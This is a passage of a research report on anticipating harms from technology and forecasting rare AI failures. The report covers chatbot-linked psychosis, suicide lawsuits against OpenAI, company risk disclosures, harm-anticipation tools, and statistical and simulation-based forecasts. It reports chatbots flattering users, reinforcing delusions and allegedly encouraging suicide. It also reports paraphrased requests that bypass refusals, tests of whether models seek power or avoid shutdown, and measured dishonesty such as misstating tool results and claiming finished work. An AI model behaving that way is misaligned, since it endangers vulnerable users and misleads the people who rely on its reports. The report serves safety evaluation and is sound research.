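| Delusions, psychosis or mania (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August version did worst on the two tests that did not exist when OpenAI launched it, partly because OpenAI built its tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The scores therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, but they show that progress on sycophancy had not been enough to make the model respond well to delusions.

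The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks in the table, since a company can train a model to do well on its own tests. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the models' responses in difficult conversations found that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer bad answers than GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even experts are not always sure what a good answer looks like.

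OpenAI said it would run both new tests on future models, and it reported GPT-5.1's results that November. A standard test came about fourteen months after the warning in the GPT-4o system card.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, a study of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, separates cases in which a chatbot acts as a "catalyst", bringing on psychotic symptoms in a healthy person, from those in which it is an "amplifier" of existing symptoms. The evidence for amplification is stronger.

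*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Excerpts from his conversations show a chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. But drugs had brought on his manic episode, so the chatbot was at most one of several causes.

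Larger collections of cases have similar problems. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm from a survey. About 32% of the people had a history of mental illness, and 45% were suspected of having a new one. The most common delusion was that the AI was conscious. But people who blame a chatbot are more likely to answer such a survey, and some first episodes of mental illness will coincide with chatbot use by chance. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would become psychotic for the first time each year even if the chatbot had no effect.

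Chat logs give a better view of what happens during a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) covers about 390,000 messages from people who had delusional conversations. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the person influenced the chatbot. This is good evidence that the chatbots did more than echo what people told them. But everyone in the sample had delusional conversations, so the logs cannot show whether these people would have become ill without the chatbots.

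Experiments can establish cause and effect, but so far they have measured milder outcomes. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), daily conversations with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games. In the trial reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people were assigned to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks, and sycophantic advice made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. The difference between the two trials suggests that how a chatbot behaves matters more than whether people use one.

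A trial that tried to make volunteers psychotic would be unethical, and it would need to follow about 180,000 people for a year to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of new psychotic disorders. OpenAI is better placed than anyone to study the question because it already assigns users to different models at random. If each group had a million people, about 700 in each would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and an increase of a fifth under one model would be detectable. OpenAI's October figures include no such comparison. The results would need careful interpretation, since a friendlier model might simply get more people to talk about their symptoms.

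### The lawsuits

The first widely reported case concerned another company, Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let her main claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled before the court ruled on their merits, according to Mondaq. OpenAI therefore had public notice of such an allegation six months before its April 2025 update.

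The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and encouraged his most destructive thoughts (Courthouse News). Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the update cannot explain his death. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes a post that OpenAI published on the day of the suit, in which the company admitted that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In court, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025). It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

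Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". If such warnings were given before the May 2024 launch, OpenAI knew more than it wrote in the system card. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over the two deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

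California's courts began coordinating twelve of the cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

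State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight others on 14 October. They accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe while it encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, and of using sycophancy to make people dependent on it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They are therefore not eight independent assessments of the evidence.

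One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had added its mental health tests. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental illness, and allege that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself, and later agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after his death. The court has not yet examined these claims. In OpenAI's own test using difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the improved model of October 2025 still gave an unacceptable answer about one time in eleven.

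## Which kinds of harm were foreseeable, and why were others missed?

The cases so far include six main kinds of harm. In this table, a harm counts as named if anyone warned of it in writing, whether or not they worked for the developer.

| Kind of harm | Named | Ranked | Measured | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse with a precedent (spam, scams, cheating, organised abuse) | Usually years ahead | Propaganda too high; medical spam, cheating and the attack on Tay too low | Rarely before launch | Often early, through filters and bans |
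| Error gaps between groups (face recognition, exam grades, Robodebt) | Before wide use, by researchers or officials | Too low | By NIST and Ofqual, but apparently not for Robodebt | By some face recognition developers before 2019; by both governments only after launch |
| Compulsive use | By Facebook's staff by 2018, long after wide use | Below growth | By Facebook's 2018 survey | Mostly weak or optional limits until the 2026 settlement |
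| Feedback effects on public debate | Online "tribes" in 1994; angry comments by a Facebook employee | Too low | In part, from 2018 | In part, from 2020 |
| Harm in unfamiliar countries (Myanmar) | By outsiders, by 2013 | Too low | Not properly even in late 2018 | Mostly from 2018 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | Body image by Instagram's staff in 2019; delusions by a psychiatrist in 2023; reliance on chatbots by OpenAI in 2024 | Too low | In part | By OpenAI within days in April 2025; by Instagram after years |

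### Named early, ranked badly

Someone named each kind of harm in the table beforehand, but a few specific harms were missed. Twitter's engineers hardly discussed what angry people would do with a retweet button, and OpenAI's early lists of misuse did not include racist role-play. So many people write about technology that someone will have mentioned almost any harm, but it is harder for the developer to name the harm before wide use. OpenAI did so for scams, and Ofqual did so for its exam grades. Facebook left political hostility out of its 2012 filing and heard about the danger in Myanmar from outsiders.

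Developers were much worse at judging how large a harm would be, and usually made no estimate. Ofqual is the clearest exception, since it estimated its algorithm's errors before results day. When developers ranked harms by importance, they overrated some and underrated others. OpenAI, for example, ranked political propaganda too high and medical spam too low, so general optimism cannot fully explain the errors.

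Some developers prepared for attackers but overlooked ordinary users. OpenAI's safety tests before April 2025 mostly covered malicious use and included none for flattery. Facebook was better prepared for fake accounts than for real people before the attack on the US Capitol. This pattern does not hold for every developer, since Microsoft made the opposite mistake with Tay by underestimating attackers.

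These cases became famous because people were hurt and a court, journalist or inquiry obtained the documents. Developers who foresee a harm and quietly prevent it seldom make the news, and people soon forget warnings about harms that never happened. The table can therefore show how foresight fails, but it can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### A test on 1,901 incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of cases. It uses 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI had caused harm, and the securities filings of 328 companies involved in some of them. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. The researchers used language models to sort the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether the company had warned of the type the incident fell under.

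In half of these incidents, the company did not mention that type of risk beforehand or in its next filing. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of failure. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk before or after.

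The gap also appears within individual companies, so it does not exist only because some companies list more risks than others. Alphabet had warned in advance of the right type of risk for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. For Microsoft, the figures were 60% and none. Companies have written about more AI risks since ChatGPT appeared, and the share of all incidents they missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, they still missed 96% of harms to society from 2024 onwards.

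The filings covered most cases of false or misleading information, which needs no attacker, but missed 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. This gives little support to the idea that companies notice attackers and overlook ordinary use. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a comparison of recorded incidents with model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits. It found that developers paid little attention to fraud. Who is harmed seems to matter more than whether there is an attacker. A chatbot that gives wrong answers embarrasses its maker, whereas the victims of a fake advertisement on Facebook lose money.

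As with Facebook's 2012 filing, an omission does not prove that a company was unaware of a harm. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which has been involved in more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Its matching is generous, because a general sentence about a company's AI can count as a warning.

### What researchers say about their own foresight

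To find out why people miss harms, Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities. All 20 thought it important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had seen such consequences from their own work. Yet none looked for them proactively. They thought about them when a grant application, ethics board or conference required it, or after something had gone wrong.

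Some researchers relied on their university's ethics board to spot problems. These boards protect the people who take part in a study, and American federal rules keep them from considering wider effects on society. Other researchers thought their work was too obscure to do harm. One put a demonstration online to accompany a paper, expecting few people to try it, but it received over a million inputs designed to make it fail.

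The scientists blamed a lack of methods and the pressure to publish quickly, which resembles Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest". These reasons are plausible, but people may find it easier to tell an interviewer they lack time than that they lack interest. Half the scientists were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who have less control over what their laboratories do.

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 published papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". A quarter of the papers on theory did so, but only 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Words such as "positive" were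 more common than words such as "negative", but this is a crude measure, because a statement that denies any negative effects also contains the word "negative".

OpenAI's statement for GPT-3 was the longest, at 4,337 words. Writing more helped OpenAI name student cheating, but it didn't help the company judge how soon the cheating would come.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos closely read 300 of the statements. Some mentioned only benefits. Others named a broad field the work might affect without explaining how, or said the consequences would depend on the application. Many of the doubts authors expressed were technical, such as whether an algorithm's assumptions would hold. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), which examined 35 statements,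 found that authors treated ethics as a matter for the people who would use their work and often presumed that general-purpose algorithms are neutral.

The authors had little reason to try harder. NeurIPS told them that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and in a survey of 50 researchers cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, most had spent less than two hours on theirs. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes a question about whether the authors discussed possible negative effects. The original requirement lasted only a year and gave authors few examples to follow, so it is weak evidence about what a better-designed one could achieve.

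### Inside the companies

For *Risk Makers* (2020), Type Investigations and the online magazine OneZero interviewed more than three dozen technology experts, insiders and researchers about how companies assess risk. Few of the companies they contacted described a formal process for doing so.

Facebook widely launched Facebook Live, which let anyone broadcast video from a phone, in April 2016, reportedly under pressure from Snapchat. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer, heard about the launch only a couple of months beforehand. According to an anonymous source, the policy and safety teams also learned of it late, recommended a delay and were ignored. After the launch, staff worked around the clock to remove videos of suicides, rapes and other violence. Facebook denied that it had rushed and said it had considered what could go wrong.

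The investigation also quotes a memo by Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist who found governments using fake activity on the site to mislead their own citizens. She wrote that Facebook discounted such political abuse, compared with spam, "because of its small volume". A team that ranks risks by the number of cases will put a million junk advertisements above a few hundred fake accounts that support a president, although the fake accounts may do more damage. Stamos's team plotted risks by how common they were, how likely they were and how much harm they could do, which avoids this problem if somebody has a reasonable estimate of the harm.

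Paul Slovic, a psychologist who has studied risk for decades, told the reporters that people put little effort into imagining outcomes they don't want. He had seen the same attitude in the 1970s among nuclear engineers, who dismissed public fears as irrational until the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. But many of the insiders spoke anonymously, and because all were looking back on known failures, hindsight may have shaped their accounts.

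In *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024) assume that very few harms are deliberate, but argue that many are "willfully unforeseen", meaning that a proper analysis would have revealed them and nobody carried one out. Companies reward employees for writing code and universities reward researchers for publishing, so neither employees nor researchers gain much by looking for problems. Developers are also often far removed from the people their systems affect, who may see the harm easily. The paper comes from a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, an American research body, and draws on the task force's experience and conversations with outside experts. The task force did not test the argument on a sample of cases.

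### Imagination, data or incentive?

Baruch Fischhoff, the psychologist who ran the experiments on hindsight, told Type Investigations that "it's difficult to distinguish malice from ineptitude from cluelessness". Documents can still help, because a lack of imagination, a lack of data and a lack of incentive would each leave different evidence in them.

When developers miss a harm because they lack imagination, nobody in the company names it, but an outsider or a good question could have revealed it. The retweet button fits this explanation well, since nobody on the team seems to have had a reason to avoid the subject of harassment, and so does the computer scientist who expected few visitors. But a lack of imagination can't explain Robodebt, because government lawyers had described its central problem before it began.

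If a company had missed a harm for lack of data, somebody would have named the harm without being able to say how large it was, and the company would have acted soon after it found out. OpenAI's sycophantic update is the best example, because its testers had no figures to support their unease and the company reversed the update within days. OpenAI's wrong guesses about GPT-3 also fit, since nobody had yet watched thousands of people use such a model. TikTok does not fit because, according to Kentucky's lawsuit, it launched its time limit knowing that the limit barely worked.

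If incentives were the problem, a company would act quickly on harms that cost it money and slowly on harms that fell on other people, even with good evidence of both. After its 2018 ranking change, Facebook responded much faster to lost users than to evidence of harm to public debate. The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues studied follow the same pattern, though the researchers could not observe what each incident cost the company.

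Incentives can also explain why data are missing. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, reportedly justified keeping beauty filters by saying he had seen no data showing harm. A company that does not look for an unwelcome fact can later truthfully say it did not know. It is therefore risky to accept a lack of data as an excuse without asking who could have collected the data and at what cost.

One weakness of the incentive explanation is that a critic can find a financial motive for almost any decision. It also has counterexamples. OpenAI held back GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse that then barely appeared, and Google's chief executive rejected a plan to pay YouTube's creators by engagement, partly for fear of filter bubbles.

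On balance, incentives best explain the large companies' behavior, because somebody had usually named the harm well before the company acted, and in several cases staff had also measured it. A lack of data better explains the poor rankings at AI laboratories, whose products were new. A lack of imagination seems to have been the main problem only for a few features that small teams designed. The best evidence for telling these explanations apart is what a company did in the year after it first saw reliable figures, which is another reason to want the dates of internal studies as well as their results.

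### Do tools for anticipating harm work?

Designers have produced card decks and worksheets that prompt developers to think about who might suffer from a product. Pang and Reinecke (2023), in *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, note that people have often assumed these aids work in practice. Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, none of whom used any of them. Formal questionnaires have had some testing. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes a classroom study in which student teams filled in one of three existing forms for an imaginary video chatbot. The forms showed some potential to help people imagine harms, but the students doubted how well the exercise would help them foresee harms.

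Newer aids use language models. BLIP, for example, collects articles about technology, summarises the harmful effects they describe and sorts them into ten areas of life, such as health and politics. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) tested BLIP with nine researchers who worked on social media, voice assistants or virtual reality. Each researcher first listed bad consequences of their technology from memory, then searched online for more, then used BLIP.

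| Stage | New consequences listed | Areas of life covered | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 6.1 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| Online search | 3.9 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| BLIP | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10.5 |

The figures are averages per person. BLIP did well considering that people used it last, after they had already given the obvious answers, though they also spent longer on it. The more important limitation is that BLIP showed them summaries of harms that journalists had already reported, and the researchers counted any consequence that existed or seemed realistic. The trial therefore measured how many known problems people could find, which is useful but easier than predicting a new one.

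In a second trial, six researchers used BLIP to look for problems relevant to their own projects. They saved an average of 7.7 articles each in about 13 minutes. One researcher, who worked on models that adapt to a user's preferences, had not realised that too much personalisation could be harmful. Only three agreed that they would use BLIP for future projects.

AHA!, short for Anticipating Harms of AI, is more systematic. A user describes a planned system, and the program combines each kind of person the system might affect with each way the system might fail. For a hiring system, one combination is a qualified applicant whom the system rejects. The program then begins a story from that person's point of view, stopping at words such as "you may be harmed because", and somebody else completes it.

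In *AHA!*, Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave these unfinished stories about five imaginary systems to 98 paid online workers and to GPT-3. Of the 4,113 answers, only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. For software that screens employees' messages, the average number of kinds of harm per affected group was 13.7 for the workers, 14.1 for GPT-3, and 19.2 for both together. The researchers concluded that people and the model complement each other, but combining their answers also roughly doubled the total, which would have increased the variety anyway.

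Whether a story described a single error or a repeated one made no significant difference to the kinds of harm that people and GPT-3 described. The wording may have been too subtle, since in one example the only real change was from "a post" to "posts". Still, AHA! in this form would give a developer little help in working out what changes when an error happens a million times.

Buçinca and colleagues also showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI (RAI). The specialists found harms they believed they would have missed, but warned that the tool replaced the work of thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. A team that receives hundreds of plausible harms still has to decide which few to work on, and developers in the famous cases ranked harms badly. The team also has to be willing to do the review, and *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) takes its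 title from practitioners who see no need for one.

The instructions to the language model can at least make its warnings easier to check. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) has GPT-4.1 describe exactly how a risk would show itself. Its instructions call for a warning that software marks down CVs with non-English names, rather than "Creates bias in the system". Someone could later check whether the software had marked down those CVs. But the tool also sorts every risk into one of the six categories from DeepMind's early taxonomy, which might discourage ideas that fit none of them.

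RiskLens is also meant to help with ranking. It compares a new product with 2,034 past AI incidents, picks the most relevant and suggests how likely, harmful and urgent a similar failure would be. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 21 people, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. But the study had no control group, and people who spend another hour on a plan will usually think they have improved it.

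Tang and colleagues also trained the tool on products and incidents up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. In 85% of cases, GPT-4o preferred the incident chosen by the tool to the one chosen by a simpler text search. Judged by GPT-4o, then, the tool still worked on newer products. GPT-4o had also supplied the ratings used to train the tool, although it agreed with a human on 86% of a sample of 50 earlier comparisons.

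None of these trials checked whether the predicted harms later occurred, so nobody knows how many of the warnings were correct. Tang and colleagues had much of the data needed to find out, including 9,688 products from before November 2024 and 1,688 incidents added to the collection after that. They could have recorded the tool's warnings about the older products and then looked for matching incidents. Most of these products are probably too small for their failures to make the news, so this check would work better on products with millions of users.

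## Can the failure rate of a released model be forecast from small tests?

Unlike the tools for imagining harms, two recent methods produce a number that can later be compared with what happened. Researchers at Anthropic look for the prompts that come closest to causing a failure in a small test, then extrapolate to the worst prompt among many more. OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model before releasing it and counts the bad answers.

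### Elicitation probability

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time, as Broadwater observed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the Anthropic study by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a single sampled response to it shows a specified unwanted behaviour. If a chatbot refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, p is about 0.001.

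Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing a model with one answer per request can miss most of the harmful requests it will sometimes comply with. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models that anyone can download. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

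Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The *worst-query risk* is the highest p among n queries. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose p exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 10,000 people each send a query that has a 0.0001 probability of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even though no single query would worry a tester.

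### Why the forecast is a straight line

The highest p rises as the number of queries grows, because a larger collection contains stranger queries. But p cannot exceed 1, so it can't keep rising by equal amounts. Jones and colleagues therefore convert it to a score with no upper limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A p of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, a p of 0.01 has −1.53, and a p of 0.99 has 4.6.

They then assume that, among the high scores, each equal step up the scale cuts the share of queries that get that far by the same factor. Suppose that a tenth of the queries that reach any high score also reach a score 0.4 higher. If one query in 100 reaches −1.93, then one in 1,000 reaches −1.53 and one in 10,000 reaches −1.13. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds 0.4 to the highest score to expect. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption is

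ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The highest of n scores should lie roughly where S equals 1/n. Substituting 1/n for S gives

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

so the highest score grows in a straight line with ln n.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century. The theory shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has the kind of tail described above. Jones and colleagues have no proof that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type. They offer an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They expected a similar line because keeping the worst of more and more queries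 is also a form of optimisation. The accuracy of the forecasts supports the assumption better than this analogy does.

To make a forecast, a tester estimates p for each of m queries, converts the results to scores and ranks them. The tester assumes that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed the i-th highest score. With 1,000 test queries, about one query in a thousand would exceed the top score and about one in a hundred would exceed the tenth. The tester then uses ordinary least-squares regression to fit a line to only the ten highest scores, and extends the line to the planned number of uses.

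Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a p of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.01. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the trend is a straight line on the score scale, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 (tested) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
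| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 0.13 |

In this example, no query the developer saw worked more than one time in a hundred, but the developer should expect at least one of 100,000 users to find a query that works about one time in eight.

Small changes in the test results change the forecast a lot. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a p of 0.02 instead of 0.01, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.29, and with a p of 0.005 it would be 0.04. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

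### How accurate the extrapolation was

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics in chemistry and biology. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give one particular harmful answer to each query. Using 100 to 1,000 of these queries, they forecast the highest probability they would find among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

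The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p is log-normally distributed. Its forecasts were off by a factor of more than 200 on average, compared with about 50 for the straight-line method. The direction of the errors matters more, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

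An average error of 50-fold is still large, and means that some forecasts missed by more than a hundredfold. Most of the probabilities were so small that these errors made little practical difference. For behaviour frequency, where errors in estimating the tail matter more, the straight-line method was off by a factor of about 6 on average and the log-normal method by a factor of more than 4,000.

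Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence requires little computing power, but a harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing the key information. The forecasts were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. In some cases, no query in the small set produced the key information more than half the time, but one in the larger set did. The forecasts predicted this in 75% of those cases. The method also worked reasonably well on multiple-choice questions in which one option would give the model more power or keep it from being switched off, though a model's answers may not match what it does when it can act.

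The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting a billion uses from 1,000 tests would require extrapolating by a factor of a million. They point out that this is only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, which is true of the graph, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. They also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source, which a developer can't do with queries that people have yet to write.

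### What later tests found

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

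Their explanation is that a small test can miss an entire kind of prompt. Suppose one user in 5,000 disguises a request with a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of including no such request. In that case, all ten of its highest scores come from ordinary requests, and the line through them might well lead to the 0.13 in the table. But 100,000 real queries would include about twenty with a p of 0.9. A better way of drawing the line wouldn't help, because the ordinary requests contain no information about the trick.

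Schwarzer and Niekum also identify a smaller error in the other direction. The usual way of assigning a rarity to each of the ten scores makes the forecast too high on average, even if the tail is perfectly straight. That may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

One proposal is to retrain the model until its worst failures fall on the line used for the forecast. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. But without a safeguard against making the model worse, retraining improved the forecast while raising the model's highest chance of revealing the password from 0.11 to over 0.5. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the much larger systems that companies release.

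Angell and colleagues addressed a different problem, the large number of samples needed to measure a small p. They alter a model's internal signals so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version and then correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the real one, they count each occurrence as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples they could estimate a p of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the same number of ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including any failures. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside testers do not. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate small probabilities and suggests using the results as inputs to the straight-line forecast.

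More efficient measurement also showed how much wording matters. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, without designing the paraphrases to get around safeguards. One paraphrase raised Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the highest chance of a harmful answer among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But this was a far easier task than forecasting real use, because a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts, and the larger part was little more than twice the size of the smaller.

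### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes five steps. First, the researchers take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. Second, the unreleased model writes the next reply. Third, an automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The audit is meant to catch problems for which no release test exists, as was the case for sycophancy when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025.

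In the fourth step, the researchers add any new problems to their list, finalize the instructions that another language model uses to grade each reply, and count how often each problem occurs. These rates are the forecast. Finally, if the company releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations the same way and publish how far off the forecast was.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of bad behaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate, help with self-harm and reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The sample excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models.

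### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The simplest prediction is whether a problem will become more or less common. The simulation can be compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts from real conversations, on nine categories of content over three releases. In 13 of those 27 cases, the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

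That is a clear advantage, though somewhat smaller than the headline figures suggest. Three of the older tests' six errors concerned extremism, where no model had given a bad answer, so the tests could not show a change. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16. The team also made nine of the 13 predictions after OpenAI had released the models.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the forecasts correlated strongly with the true rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some problems are hundreds of times as common as others, so any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will correlate well. A stricter test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that assumes no change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). The table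 gives some of the best and worst results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
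| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

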